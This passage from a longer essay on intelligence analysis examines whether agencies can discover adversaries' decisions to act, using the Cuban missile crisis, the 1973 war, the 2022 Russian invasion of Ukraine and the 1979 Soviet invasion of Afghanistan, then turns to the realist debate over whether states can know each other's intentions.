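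Without direct evidence, the estimators reasoned from Soviet habits. Moscow had been cautious in earlier Cold War crises, and they assumed it knew how strongly Americans felt about Cuba. Kent believed that such reasoning usually works, because a foreign leader is normally sane, has to consult advisers, knows his country's traditional interests and is well informed. This leaves him few options, so an analyst can predict which he will take. The method fails when the leader "zigs violently" off his normal course. Kent said the estimators had failed because "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake".

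He even found some vindication in the outcome. Khrushchev's retreat on 28 October showed that he had misjudged the Americans, whereas the estimators had judged their own country's mood correctly. This is a poor defence, because the estimators needed to know how Khrushchev expected Washington to react, and judging the American mood correctly told them little about that.

In *The Perils of Analysis*, a critique in the CIA's own journal, Smith (2007) argues that Kent knew most of the traps and fell into some of them anyway. Kent had insisted that an analyst must see the world through the enemy's eyes, but Smith replies that Kent's own model of a Soviet leader was essentially a Russian-speaking Western rational actor. Smith also objects that the estimators never stated or tested their assumption that Moscow understood American anger over Castro. If they had, he suggests, Washington might have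 explained that anger to the Soviets. He calls the underlying problem the paradox of expertise, meaning that specialists are badly placed to notice a radical change in their own field.

However, Smith's history partly undercuts his point about the assumption. He writes that Khrushchev saw the United States as aggressive, feared an invasion of Cuba, and calculated that the Americans would not dare to act once the missiles were operational. Khrushchev may therefore have understood American hostility perfectly well. The analysts who wrote the estimate probably went wrong in the next step, when they inferred that fear of an American attack would make him hold back, whereas it made him send missiles.

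The Presidium's records, which Kent could not see, also weaken one of his excuses. He wrote that his experts could not have foreseen the temporary victory of an "aberrant faction" in the leadership. Ivanov's notes describe a unanimous decision after every member had spoken. Khrushchev had consulted widely, as Kent expected a leader to do, and still went ahead.

John McCone, the Director of Central Intelligence, guessed correctly that the Soviets would take the risk. He told a group of senior officials so on 10 August and held to this view despite Kent's opposition. CIA's *Telegram 25591 to McCone, September 20*, part of the cable traffic during his honeymoon in France, questions the estimate's conclusion about the missiles. It raises the possibility that Moscow "might take an unexpected risk" to gain a base it could trade for concessions elsewhere. This too was an argument from the logic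 of the situation, not from a stolen document, so McCone did not know the answer any more than Kent did. But his hunch was valuable because aerial photographs could answer the question. He pressed for reconnaissance flights, and on 14 October a U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites.

Aerial photographs revealed only part of the Soviet deployment in Cuba. Nuclear warheads were on the island from 4 October to 1 December, and according to the National Security Archive, American intelligence detected none of them. Planners in Washington assumed that the long-range missiles had warheads but discounted the possibility of tactical ones, meant for use against an invading army. They learned otherwise in 1992, when General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped to plan the operation, told a conference in Havana about the tactical warheads. A draft order would have let local commanders fire these weapons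 if the Americans attacked and Moscow was out of reach. The defence minister never signed it, though Gribkov said the minister had given the same authority orally. An American spy who stole the draft would have had to guess whether it described a conditional intention or a rejected proposal. Historians still argue about this, and the answer may never come out.

### Egypt and Israel, 1973

Anwar Sadat, the president of Egypt, told his senior commanders on 24 October 1972 that he meant to go to war with the weapons they had. Israel had occupied the Sinai peninsula since 1967, and the Egyptian army could not retake all of it. Sadat wanted a limited war in which his troops would cross the Suez Canal and hold a strip of the far bank under the cover of anti-aircraft missiles, to force the superpowers to take up the dispute. Several generals objected, and within days he dismissed his war minister.

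Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not attack until it had long-range aircraft or missiles that could threaten Israel's airfields and cities, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Israelis came to call this theory "the conception". It drew on good secret reporting about what the Egyptian leaders thought they needed, and for a time it probably described their position accurately.

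Israel had discovered a conditional intention. Sadat then dropped the condition, because he could seize a strip of the canal bank without command of the air over Israel, but the analysts kept watching for the bombers. Unlike Kent, who never had a report of the Soviet decision, they had reports that were once correct and relied on them for too long. A stolen secret about a leader's intention needs rechecking from time to time, particularly when he has just replaced the generals who disagreed with him.

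One of Israel's sources was Ashraf Marwan, an aide to Sadat and the son-in-law of Sadat's predecessor, Gamal Abdel Nasser, who had offered his services to Israel around 1970. In the spring of 1973 Marwan and others warned of an attack, and the Israeli army raised its readiness. Major General Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought war unlikely, and none came. Historians disagree about whether Sadat had postponed a real attack or had never planned one for that spring. If he had postponed it, Marwan's warning was accurate when he gave it, but its apparent failure still strengthened Zeira's position.

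By the autumn there were many signs of war. On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan met the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, in secret and told her that the Syrian army was in position to attack. Egypt moved its troops to the canal under the pretext of an annual exercise. In the last days before the war the Soviet Union flew its advisers' families out of both Arab countries, and Israeli aerial photographs showed an exceptional concentration of Egyptian forces. On 5 October Zeira's analysts listed many of these signs in a report and still concluded that Egypt was unlikely to open fire. Someone who believed that Sadat lacked the means for war could explain almost all of the signs as an exercise in Egypt and nervousness in Syria.

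Marwan then asked for an urgent meeting. Zvi Zamir, who headed Israel's foreign intelligence service, the Mossad, flew to London and saw him late on the night of 5 October. Marwan told him that Egypt and Syria would attack the next day, towards sunset. Zamir's message reached Israel before dawn on 6 October, which was Yom Kippur, the Jewish day of fasting, and the government began to call up its reserves that morning. The attack started at about two in the afternoon. Israel had about ten hours of warning, but its defence plans assumed at least 48.

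Marwan's error about the hour may show how late the last details of a decision can be settled. The Egyptians had preferred to attack late in the day and the Syrians at dawn, each so that the sun would be in the enemy's eyes. They agreed on two o'clock only a few days before the war, and Marwan, who was abroad, may not have heard. Zeira later argued that Marwan had been a double agent who meant to deceive Israel. Mossad veterans have rejected this claim, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that his message brought forward the mobilisation.

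Even Sadat's allies may not have known what he intended. Saad el-Shazly, the Egyptian chief of staff, later wrote that Egypt meant to stop near the canal but showed the Syrians a plan for a much deeper advance into Sinai to persuade them to join the war. If so, an Israeli spy in Damascus could have stolen a genuine document that Syria's president believed, and it would have misled Israel about Egypt's aims.

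### Russia and Ukraine, 2021 to 2022

The Soviet records give a day for Khrushchev's decision, and Egyptian memoirs give one for Sadat's. No comparable source exists for Vladimir Putin's decision to invade Ukraine. Outsiders know what his army did before the invasion on 24 February 2022, but not when he made up his mind, so it is hard to judge how early foreign agencies discovered his decision.

American officials say they had penetrated parts of Russia's political and military leadership. By October 2021 they thought a major attack was likely and knew that the Russians expected to take Kyiv within 72 hours. In December they said in briefings that 70,000 Russian troops were near the border and that Russia planned to have up to 175,000, in about a hundred battalion groups, ready for an offensive early in the new year. British officials had noticed that units sent to Belarus for the large Zapad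 exercise in September had not gone home and had left big stocks of ammunition there. Medical supplies arrived later, including blood, which an army has little reason to bring if it is bluffing.

US officials still kept saying that Putin had not made a final decision. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said so in December, after the director of the CIA had been to Moscow, and this remained the dominant view into January. They had good reason to be cautious, because the same preparations would also have served a bluff. Estonia's foreign intelligence service forecast in its annual report that the troops would be ready from the second half of February and that only a political decision would then be needed.

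The Americans may also have lacked a source close enough to Putin to tell them more. Former intelligence officials told The Intercept (2022) that they doubted Washington could read his personal communications, and thought it more likely that the agencies had intercepted the communications of other people in the government and the army. As Putin issued orders, more and more officials had to know about them and tell others, so a plan on this scale could not stay secret for long. Such intercepts are good evidence of preparations and orders, but much weaker evidence of what a president may still be considering.

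On 18 February 2022 Biden told reporters that he was "convinced" Putin had decided on war. RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal*, a commentary from a London defence institute, links this change in Biden's assessment to American intelligence that Russian commanders had received orders to proceed with an invasion. Russia attacked six days later. Orders to commanders are much better evidence of a decision than tank deployments, but Biden may have learned of the decision some time after Putin made it. Without records from Moscow, we can't tell whether earlier statements that Putin was undecided were correct or whether he had decided months before and told almost nobody.

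The dates officials gave were less reliable. They had thought an attack likely on 20 January, and Biden told allies it could come on 16 February. Each day without an attack gave sceptics another reason to doubt the next warning, much as the quiet spring of 1973 had done for Zeira.

Most of the sceptics accepted the facts about the Russian army. An unnamed German official told the *Financial Times* that Germany had the same intelligence as the Americans and British but interpreted it differently. France's military intelligence service had also followed the build-up since the Zapad exercise. General Thierry Burkhard, the French chief of defence staff, said afterwards that his analysts had expected the conquest of Ukraine to have a "monstrous cost" and thought that Russia had other options. They also expected Russia to delay any attack until the weather improved. Intelligence from allies changed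 their minds only on the evening before the invasion.

*Blinded by Bias* (2025), a study from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, examines why some NATO members did not see the danger. Its chapter on France points to the belief that a large war would be irrational, disbelief in what Putin said he wanted, and a commitment to the Normandy Format, the talks on Ukraine between France, Germany, Russia and Ukraine. In the preface, the historian Beatrice Heuser mostly blames misread evidence and cognitive bias. The French case supports her, because Burkhard's analysts correctly expected heavy Russian losses, which American officials put at some 300,000 casualties by August 2023, but wrongly assumed that Putin expected them too. If Russia's leaders hoped to be in Kyiv within three days, they would have expected far smaller losses. Like Kent's estimators, the French reasoned that the adversary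 would not make such a large mistake.

In Germany, Bruno Kahl, the head of the foreign intelligence service, said in late January that Putin had not yet decided. He later maintained that his service had been confident of an invasion two weeks before it began. But on 16 February the service told a parliamentary committee that the order to attack had not been given, and Kahl reportedly told the director of the CIA that there would be no invasion. Both statements are hard to reconcile with his later account. Kahl was in Ukraine for talks when the war began and had to be evacuated. In 2023 he conceded that the Americans and British had been a "little more courageous" in their judgments.

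John Keiger offers less flattering explanations in an opinion piece for *The Spectator*. He suspects that European agencies told their leaders what they wanted to hear, and that the leaders had reasons to hope, since Germany and Italy depended on Russian gas and France had large investments in Russia. He adds that the French had been right to reject British and American claims about Iraq's weapons in 2003. This last explanation is the easiest to defend as reasoning, because a government that cannot inspect its ally's sources has to judge them partly by their record, and the record on this kind of question was bad.

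Kyiv had the most at stake, and its misjudgment was more specific. Its commanders expected the main attack in the Donbas, the eastern region where they had been fighting Russian-backed forces since 2014. They thought the Russian troops north of Kyiv were a diversion, because the ground there was unsuitable for an offensive and the force looked too small to take the city. The force did prove too small, but the Russians evidently thought it was large enough, and at the start they outnumbered the defenders there by twelve to one. President Volodymyr Zelensky also feared for the economy, which talk of war was already damaging, and in January he asked Biden to tone down the messaging.

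His public warnings against panic did not show what he privately believed. NV (2026), a Ukrainian news outlet, reports that he has since said on a podcast that he did not believe Russia would launch a full-scale invasion. In his view, Ukraine's partners should have acted beforehand to force Putin to negotiate. He was speaking more than four years later, and as a politician he has an interest in spreading the blame, but an adviser and American officials had also said earlier that he did not expect a full-scale invasion.

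European leaders had meanwhile kept talking to Putin, who certainly knew whether he would invade. *Він знав усе* (2026), from the Ukrainian television channel 24 Канал, reports Zelensky's account that Putin personally assured them, the day before the invasion, that there would be no war. If this is accurate, they had better access to the decision-maker than any spy working for the United States, but they learned less about his plans from talking to him than from his army's supply trucks.

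### Access, belief and time

| | Cuba, 1962 | Egypt, 1973 | Russia, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the leader decided | 24 May, final on 10 June | 24 October 1972 | Unknown |
| When he acted | Missiles in Cuba by 9 September | 6 October 1973 | 24 February 2022 |
| Best known access | None to the leadership | An aide to the president | Probably officials and officers below Putin |
| Who doubted an attack or deployment | Kent's estimators | Israeli military intelligence | Kyiv, Paris and Berlin |
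| What changed their minds | Photographs of the sites | Marwan's message, hours ahead | Last-minute intelligence for Paris; the attack itself for others |

Access explains less of this than one might expect. Israel had a better-placed source than any the United States is known to have had in Moscow in either crisis, but the United States gave much longer warning in 2022. The Americans also shared much of their intelligence with Paris and Kyiv, but neither was persuaded until the end. Readers weigh a report about a decision against what they already believe about the adversary. In all three cases, the doubters believed the move would be foolish. They were largely right about Cuba and Ukraine, but less so about Egypt, where Sadat had found a smaller war that suited his means. The belief misled them equally whether or not it was right, because the adversary acted on his own estimate of the risks.

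That estimate is often more useful to know than the date of an attack. If Kent had known that Khrushchev expected the finished missiles to keep the Americans out, the deployment would have looked much less like a blunder no cautious leader would make. In 2021, American officials did know that the Russians expected Kyiv to fall in three days. That belief made an invasion look sensible from Moscow, and knowing about it may be one reason the Americans took the plans seriously when the French did not. They were worse at judging whether the belief was true. Western agencies overrated the Russian army and underrated Ukraine's ability to resist it, so in this case they judged an intention better than a capability.

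A long interval between decision and action gives observers more chances to discover a plan, but it also gives the leader time to change it. The Soviets needed three months to get missiles to Cuba, and the Egyptians needed almost a year to prepare their crossing. In that time, more people have to know, and equipment has to move where a camera can see it. But an early report can go out of date if the leader revises the plan, as Khrushchev did in September, or postpones it, as Sadat may have done in the spring. Douglas Nicoll, a British intelligence official who reviewed the subject in the 1980s, found that planning and training for an attack may take up to a year, while the final mobilisation and deployment may be quite brief. A government that waits for proof of the final order will therefore usually have little time to act on it.

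Three famous cases can't show how often agencies discover such decisions. Historians study these three because each ended in a crisis or a war. The leader also went ahead in each, so an analyst who always predicted the worst would have been right every time, although Kent was surely correct that officials soon stop listening to such an analyst. A fair test would include decisions that leaders made and then quietly cancelled, build-ups that really were exercises or bluffs, and plans that an agency discovered early and its government prevented without publicity. Agencies have good reason to keep those successes secret, to protect their sources, and the only record of a cancelled plan may be a file that is still classified.

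## When no decision had been made, what could be known?

In March 1979 the Soviet leadership considered sending troops to Afghanistan and decided against it, but in December it sent them. Khrushchev in 1962 and Sadat in 1973 had already made up their minds while foreign analysts were still guessing, but for most of 1979 nobody in Moscow knew whether the Soviet Union would invade Afghanistan. Records of the Soviet discussions have since come out, so we can compare what a perfectly placed spy could have reported with what American analysts worked out without one.

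Afghan communists had taken power in a coup in April 1978. Their leader, Nur Mohammed Taraki, and his deputy, Hafizullah Amin, pushed through reforms that angered tribal and Islamic groups, and executed many of their opponents. By March 1979 a revolt had spread to the army. Troops in the western city of Herat mutinied, and Taraki asked Moscow for help.

### Three days in March

The Politburo, as the Presidium was called by then, met on 17, 18 and 19 March. On the first day, according to the Wilson Center's *Transcript of CPSU CC Politburo Discussions on Afghanistan* (1979), its members talked as if they might soon have to intervene. Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, said that "under no circumstances may we lose Afghanistan". Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, agreed, though he expected the world to call them aggressors. Dmitri Ustinov, the defence minister, had two plans ready. The first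 would fly an airborne division into Afghanistan in a single day and place two more divisions at the border. The second would send two divisions across the border. The premier, Alexei Kosygin, wanted to keep force as a last resort. Andrei Kirilenko, who chaired the meeting in Leonid Brezhnev's absence, asked whom the troops would be fighting.

Kosygin then telephoned Taraki, who wanted Soviet Tajiks in Afghan uniforms to drive tanks and let slip that almost nobody supported his government. When the Politburo met again, Andropov said that only Soviet bayonets could put down the revolt, but he ruled out using them. Gromyko agreed and said that an invasion would mean losing détente, arms control and a planned meeting between Brezhnev and President Carter. No one now argued for sending troops. Brezhnev attended on the third day and approved the refusal, saying that "the time is not right for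 us to become entangled in that war". Ustinov also opposed intervention, but he mentioned that he was forming three divisions in the nearby military districts and had three regiments that could reach Afghanistan in three hours. He asked permission to hold exercises on the border.

A spy who photographed the minutes that evening could have truthfully reported that the Soviet leaders did not intend to send troops and that their general secretary had said so. If her agency had concluded that the Soviet Union would stay out of Afghanistan, it would have been right for nine months and then badly wrong. The leaders had decided how to respond to the crisis in front of them. They had not yet decided what they would do in December, after events that none of them foresaw, so the minutes could not contain that decision.

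Her report would also have depended on which pages she got. The first day's discussion alone would have suggested that an invasion was close. The second day's might have suggested that nobody had ever considered one, since Andropov assured his colleagues that the Afghans had not been talking about Soviet troops the day before. Douglas MacEachin, a former head of the CIA's analytical branch, points out in *Predicting the Soviet Invasion of Afghanistan* that they had been. He suspects that the members talked privately between the two sessions and learned what Brezhnev thought.

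The surviving documents may make the Soviet leaders look more reluctant than they were. Moscow turned down many Afghan requests for troops in 1979, and MacEachin observes that more papers seem to have come out about these refusals than about any other part of the story. Former Soviet officials defend the invasion as an answer to Afghan pleas, so they have a reason to publicise how long they resisted them. But the March transcript also records the leaders' reasons for their reluctance, and a careful reader could have asked what would happen if those reasons weakened.

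### From refusal to invasion

The Afghan leadership split in September. On his way home from Havana, Taraki stopped in Moscow, where Brezhnev embraced him. He then returned to Kabul to confront Amin. On 14 September palace guards shot at Amin, who escaped and seized power. He had Taraki killed on 8 October. On 27 October he spent forty minutes alone with Archer Blood, an American diplomat, and asked for better relations with the United States.

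The National Security Archive (2019) identifies Taraki's murder and Amin's meeting with Blood as the two events that most alarmed Moscow. It relies partly on Georgy Kornienko, Gromyko's deputy, who wrote that the murder changed Brezhnev's mind. The meeting worried Andropov, who feared that Amin would go over to the Americans, as Sadat had done a few years earlier.

Amin may not have known how far he would lean towards Washington. Blood thought he genuinely wanted better relations but could not tell whether he needed money, wanted to depend less on Moscow, or hoped to confuse his enemies. Blood even wondered whether the Soviets had coached Amin. The Soviet leaders also faced a mystery, and they assumed the worst. In his *Personal memorandum Andropov to Brezhnev* of 1 December, Andropov (1979) warned that there was "no guarantee" that Amin would not turn to the West to protect his own power.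 Afghan communists in exile, led by Babrak Karmal, had a plan to overthrow Amin and had asked about Soviet military help. Andropov thought the two Soviet battalions already in Kabul would be enough, but he advised keeping a larger force near the border in case something went wrong.

By then most of the arguments from March had changed, as the transcript, Andropov's memorandum and MacEachin's study show between them.

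| Argument in March | Position by the end of December |
|---|---|
| Troops would wreck détente and the SALT II arms treaty | The treaty was in trouble in the US Senate, and European allies had agreed to take new American missiles |
| Soviet soldiers would be fighting the Afghan people | Andropov had proposed a quick operation against Amin |
| The Afghan army was unreliable | It was even less reliable, with five major mutinies in eight months |
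| Moscow had no legal ground, because nobody had attacked Afghanistan from outside | Karmal's new government announced that it had asked for troops |
| Losing Afghanistan would be a serious setback | Amin looked capable of losing it to the Americans |

In March, the Afghan army's unreliability was a reason for the Soviets to stay out, because their own troops would have had to do the fighting. By December it was also a reason to go in, because the Afghan government could not survive on its own. A spy who reported the argument in March would have had to guess whether the army's unreliability would eventually count for or against intervention.

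The plan grew quickly in the first days of December. General Alexander Lyakhovsky, a Russian military historian with unusual access to the archives, found that Ustinov agreed with Andropov but insisted on sending 75,000 troops, over the objections of his senior generals. On 8 December Andropov, Ustinov and Gromyko persuaded Brezhnev. Four days later the Politburo members who were present signed a resolution without debate. According to the National Security Archive, Konstantin Chernenko, a future general secretary, wrote it out by hand so that not even the Kremlin's typists would see it. The Wilson Center's *CC CPSU Politburo Resolution # 176/125, Concerning the Situation in "A" [Afghanistan]* (1979) ratifies the "measures" the three men had proposed and puts them in charge of carrying these out, but it doesn't mention troops, so a thief would have gained little from it.

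It is hard to say exactly when the decision became final. MacEachin regards the meeting of 12 December as a formality and describes the decision as "a work in progress from its conception in March to its execution at Christmas". The National Security Archive puts the change in Soviet thinking in October. The two accounts are fairly consistent, since the military plan was largely the one Ustinov had outlined in March, and Soviet leaders became willing to use it in the autumn.

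The leaders also seem to have decided to remove Amin before they settled how. Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist who brought his notes to the West, wrote that Andropov told the KGB to contact Karmal almost as soon as Kabul announced Taraki's death. Mitrokhin did not cite specific documents, so this rests mostly on his word. If he was right, a spy in Andropov's office in November could have reported that the leaders meant to remove Amin, but not that they would send an army, because Andropov still thought two battalions might be enough.

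### What Washington expected

Within days of the March meeting, American intelligence saw two of the Soviet divisions Ustinov had named begin training and calling up some reservists. The CIA nevertheless judged that Moscow would be "most reluctant" to send large ground forces to save a government that almost all Afghans had turned against. The CIA did not have the minutes of the meeting, but its judgment accurately described the Politburo's view.

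On 24 June a Soviet diplomat, Vasily Safronchuk, also told the American chargé d'affaires in Kabul that his government had no intention of sending combat troops, and mentioned that doing so would harm SALT II. Gromyko had given the same reason in March, so Safronchuk was probably describing a real policy. But on 29 June the Politburo approved sending an airborne battalion to Bagram, an air base near Kabul, with the soldiers disguised as aircraft maintenance staff. They were there to guard Soviet aircraft. American analysts detected them in July and correctly saw no sign that they would fight elsewhere.

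On 14 September Stansfield Turner, the Director of Central Intelligence, warned the president that Soviet leaders "may be on the threshold of a decision" to commit their own forces. He expected them to do it in small steps. CIA's *A Review of Intelligence Performance in Afghanistan* records that six days later he urged Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, to have officials discuss how the United States would react to a Soviet move.

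The fullest American estimate came on 28 September. Several agencies wrote it together, and it set out what the Soviet Union might do:

- send more equipment and advisers, and let the advisers take a larger part in combat;
- send support units, such as attack helicopters;
- send a few combat units to protect Kabul and other key points; or
- take over the war with a very large army, including divisions from the western and central Soviet Union.

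The analysts thought that Moscow would rather abandon the Afghan communists than intervene on a large scale, and no agency dissented. They also named circumstances that would make a large intervention much more likely, including the prospect of an anti-Soviet government, foreign military intervention and prolonged political chaos.

The analysts had allowed for the Soviets sending an airborne division or two, or more than the five divisions in the district next to Afghanistan, but had practically ruled out anything in between. The Soviets invaded with a force of that middle size, about 30,000 troops, including two ground divisions and parts of two airborne ones. It was too small to conquer the countryside but large enough to seize Kabul and other important places. The analysts had also assumed that Soviet troops would come to help the government, but they came to kill its leader, Amin, and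 install another. American intelligence had been hearing since the summer that Moscow wanted to replace him.

More units arrived in early December. On 11 December, three days after Brezhnev had agreed to the invasion, senior analysts met to discuss a motorised rifle battalion that had just landed at Bagram. Most thought it was there to improve security and perhaps cover an evacuation. A few disagreed because the battalion had brought anti-aircraft guns. The Afghan rebels had no aircraft, so the guns made sense only if the Soviets expected trouble from the Afghan air force.

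The majority changed their minds slowly. On 17 December Turner told a White House meeting that Moscow had made "a political decision" to keep a pro-Soviet regime in power, by force if necessary. A second warning followed on 19 December, after intelligence found fuel and bridging equipment near the border crossings, but it left the size of the operation uncertain. Vice Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, head of the National Security Agency, was more definite when he telephoned on 22 December to say that a major intervention would begin within 72 hours. The airlift started on 24 December. On 27 December, the day Soviet troops killed Amin, the daily intelligence reports still suggested that any fighting would be on a small scale and in support of his government.

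American officials have judged this record differently. CIA's *Interagency Intelligence Memorandum Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency*, a review written in 1980, says that analysts gave at least ten days' warning that the Soviet Union was prepared to invade, although they could not forecast the exact timing or size. It concludes that no key policymaker should have been surprised. MacEachin, who helped prepare the warning of 19 December, replies that almost all of them were, and that the intervention had in effect begun by that date. His account is more convincing, because a warning that an army is prepared to invade concerns its capability, and policymakers needed to know that its leaders might use it. The CIA also had a reason to judge the warnings favorably, since the National Security Council had asked whether the same system would give warning of an attack on NATO.

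MacEachin criticizes the analysts for being more certain about what the Soviet leaders would decide than the leaders were themselves, not for misjudging the costs. Gromyko and Andropov had used the same arguments against an invasion in March, and many Soviet generals shared them. A joke went round the CIA that its analysts had got it right and the Soviets had got it wrong. The Vardan president's secretary had eleven crises to go on, but these analysts had no comparable record of how Brezhnev's circle behaved when a client state was collapsing, and the case that came to mind, Czechoslovakia in 1968, ended in an invasion.

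### Options, conditions and signs

An analyst can report which options an adversary is keeping open even if nobody has made a choice. Ustinov told his colleagues in March that he mentioned his regiments only to show how ready they were, and there is no need to doubt him. He was preserving the Politburo's freedom to change its mind. The Americans watched him do it, but the options in the September estimate were based mainly on what would make military sense against the rebels, with little mention of the units on alert. A list based on those units would have included an invasion by about three divisions, whether or not anyone thought it wise.

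An analyst can also identify what would tip an adversary's decision by writing a conditional estimate, which judges what the adversary would probably do if a stated condition arose. The September estimate named one useful condition, the prospect of an anti-Soviet government, which turned out to be very close to what Andropov feared. Another condition, "prolonged political chaos," was much less useful because Afghanistan was arguably in chaos already and, as MacEachin remarks, almost any path to intervention would involve some.

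Even a good condition helps only if someone notices when it has been met. A month after the estimate, Blood cabled Washington about his friendly talk with Amin. The National Security Archive comments that he seems not to have considered how the meeting might look in Moscow. Amin was still a communist and still relied on Soviet weapons, so to Washington his government did not look anti-Soviet. It would have been better to base the condition on what might persuade Moscow that it was about to lose the country. The estimate would then have covered American actions as well. American diplomats could have kept their distance from Amin or told the Soviets what he had said, though no one can know whether Andropov would have believed them.

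Third, an analyst can offer warning signs, which are steps that an adversary would have to take, or would very probably take, before acting. These were hard to use in 1979 because the most common sign kept appearing. Soviet units near Afghanistan raised their readiness in March, late August, September and October, and again in late November. An analyst who predicted an invasion each time would have been wrong the first four times.

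The most informative signs are those that would be wasteful or pointless if the leaders were still undecided. Troops can train at the border every month with little waste. It makes less sense to bring anti-aircraft guns to a war against men without aircraft, to leave mobile fuel tanks beside a road the army does not mean to use, or to occupy the main mountain pass on the way to Kabul. The blood supplies near Ukraine in 2022 were a sign of this sort. But the signs in Afghanistan all appeared after 8 December, and the last gave Washington less than a week's warning.

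The same applies to questions that stay open for years, such as whether Iran will build a nuclear weapon or China will attack Taiwan. Nye's ten-year estimate for Iran was of how long the work would take. A government can shorten that time without ever deciding to finish, which gives it the option of finishing sooner. Work on a warhead would be better evidence of a decision than a larger stock of enriched uranium, which can have civilian uses, but a government might work on a warhead only to be ready. Similarly, a stolen order telling China's forces to be able to take Taiwan by a certain year would show that China's leaders intended to have that option. Ustinov's divisions were preparing in much the same way in March 1979, when the Politburo had just declined to use them.

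### Has nobody decided?

"No decision has been made" is a factual claim that may be false, even though it sounds modest. It is safer for an agency to say that it has seen no sign of a decision, and to say whether it would expect to see one. An agency would not have expected to see a sign of the Soviet decision to send troops into Afghanistan in December 1979. Three men had already settled the matter with an ailing general secretary, and the resolution that followed was a single handwritten page that referred to Afghanistan by one letter.

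Most other senior officials in Moscow could have misled a foreign agency unintentionally. Kosygin, who had argued against intervention in March, did not sign the resolution, and Kornienko says he was in hospital. Boris Ponomarev, who sat on the Politburo's commission on Afghanistan, was apparently left out of most of the key meetings. An agent close to either man might have reported in the second week of December that the question was still open, and his source would have believed it.

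A government that has decided to act has an obvious motive to appear undecided. In mid-December, when the American ambassador in Moscow asked about the build-up, a deputy foreign minister dismissed the reports as "inventions". Moscow issued public denials on 23 December, a day before the airlift. The denials probably fooled few people in Washington, and MacEachin doubts that anyone in Moscow expected them to. At most, they might have preserved a little surprise in Afghanistan.

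An agency can also make the opposite mistake of distrusting every report of indecision and treating an open choice as closed. Its government may then give up trying to influence the choice. MacEachin thinks there was only a slim chance that Washington could have made a difference by publicising the build-up around 11 December, though publicity might have helped the generals and Politburo members who opposed the plan. By his own dating, Brezhnev had already agreed to it. October and November were more promising, because Andropov was still making his case and the size of the operation was unsettled, but few people in Washington then thought a decision was near.

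Amin suffered most from misreading Moscow. At the end of October the Politburo's commission recommended that Soviet officials go on working with him, so that he would have no reason to think they distrusted him. He kept asking for Soviet soldiers to protect him. The Bukovsky Archive's *Send special detachment to Afghanistan* (1979) contains the Politburo's reply of 6 December, which approved a special military intelligence unit for Kabul and cited his request for a battalion to defend his residence. MacEachin concludes that this was a cover for bringing in troops to overthrow him, since Andropov was recommending that to Brezhnev at about the same time. If Amin had stolen the document, he would have found a genuine Politburo decision to send the guards he wanted.

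## Why do scholars disagree about whether states can know each other's intentions?

Scholars of international politics have argued for decades about whether one state can know what another intends. They usually consider a longer period than an intelligence agency, which wants to know whether an army will attack this month or this year. The scholars ask whether a great power can ever be confident enough that a rival's plans are peaceful to stop arming against it. Pessimists say it cannot. Most of them are realists, who hold that states compete because no higher authority protects them from one another. Optimists, some of whom are also realists, say a great power can be that confident under certain conditions.

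### The pessimists' argument

John Mearsheimer argues in *Can China Rise Peacefully?* (2014) that states can measure each other's capabilities reasonably easily, because these consist largely of objects that an observer can see and count. (The war in Ukraine showed that Western agencies had overrated Russia's army even though they had counted its tanks.) But a state can never be certain of another's intentions, he writes, because they are "inside the heads of leaders". Future intentions are even harder to know, since it is almost impossible to say who will lead a country in five years, let alone what that person will think about foreign policy. Even a small chance of hostile intentions frightens a state that has nobody to call for help, and Mearsheimer thinks its best protection is to be especially powerful.

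Mearsheimer treats uncertainty about intentions as an assumption of his theory. Sebastian Rosato, a political scientist at Notre Dame, has tried to prove it. Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, argues that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its plans, and his 2021 book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, tests the claim against history. Put together, the two men's argument runs roughly as follows:

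1. A state's plans for using force are known only to a few people, who have reasons to hide or misrepresent them.
2. The evidence that outsiders can see fits peaceful plans and aggressive ones almost equally well.
3. Even if outsiders discovered the present plans, these could change, and nobody can say when or how.
4. A state therefore cannot be confident that a powerful rival is peaceful and will remain so.
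5. A mistake could be fatal and no one would come to the rescue, so the state has to compete for power.

The claims that plans are hidden and that evidence is ambiguous describe a problem of secrets, while the claim that plans may change describes a problem of mysteries. An argument that answers one of these problems may not answer the other.

Rosato's definition of intentions blurs the line between secrets and mysteries. In the 2015 International Security policy brief *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, he defines intentions as plans about the threat or use of force over the medium to long term, and says that only states know their own. That is true of decisions a state has already made. But many governments have no plan for a war ten years away, so they have nothing to hide. Rosato therefore understates his case, because much of what he calls private information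 doesn't exist yet.

He overstates his case for decisions that leaders have already made. Israel recruited an aide to Sadat, and by October 2021 the Americans knew a good deal about Russia's plan for Kyiv. But both successes concerned a particular attack, and neither revealed what Egypt or Russia would want a decade later, which a state would need to know before it could safely disarm.

### What outsiders can see

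Optimists reply that a state can infer another's intentions without stealing its secrets. The policy brief reviews the evidence they rely on and concludes that all of it is inadequate.

| Evidence | Why it might reassure a rival | Rosato's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | A state that wants only security should be peaceful | It may seek security by eliminating its rivals |
| Shared ideology | States trust others that think as they do | Such states have often fought, and nationalism divides them |
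| Democracy | Voters and antiwar groups restrain leaders | Leaders can use their authority and better information to get their way |
| Arms | A state that disarms, or buys mainly defensive weapons, is less able to attack | Great powers rarely disarm much, and they need a mix of weapons |
| Institutions | Members accept rules against aggression | The major institutions have not punished powerful members that broke the rules |
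| Past conduct | A peaceful record suggests peaceful plans | The record helps only if the leader, his goals and his circumstances are the same |

Rosato adds that aggressive and peaceful states both have reasons to mislead. An aggressor may act peacefully to put its victims at ease, and a peaceful state may act aggressively to frighten off attackers, so threats are no more reliable than reassurances as evidence of intentions.

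His objection about goals is strong. Historians have the archives and still disagree about whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union wanted security or domination. Even a correct answer would not show what either state planned to do, just as Lorne could not tell from Varda's forty-year claim to the valley whether an attack was coming.

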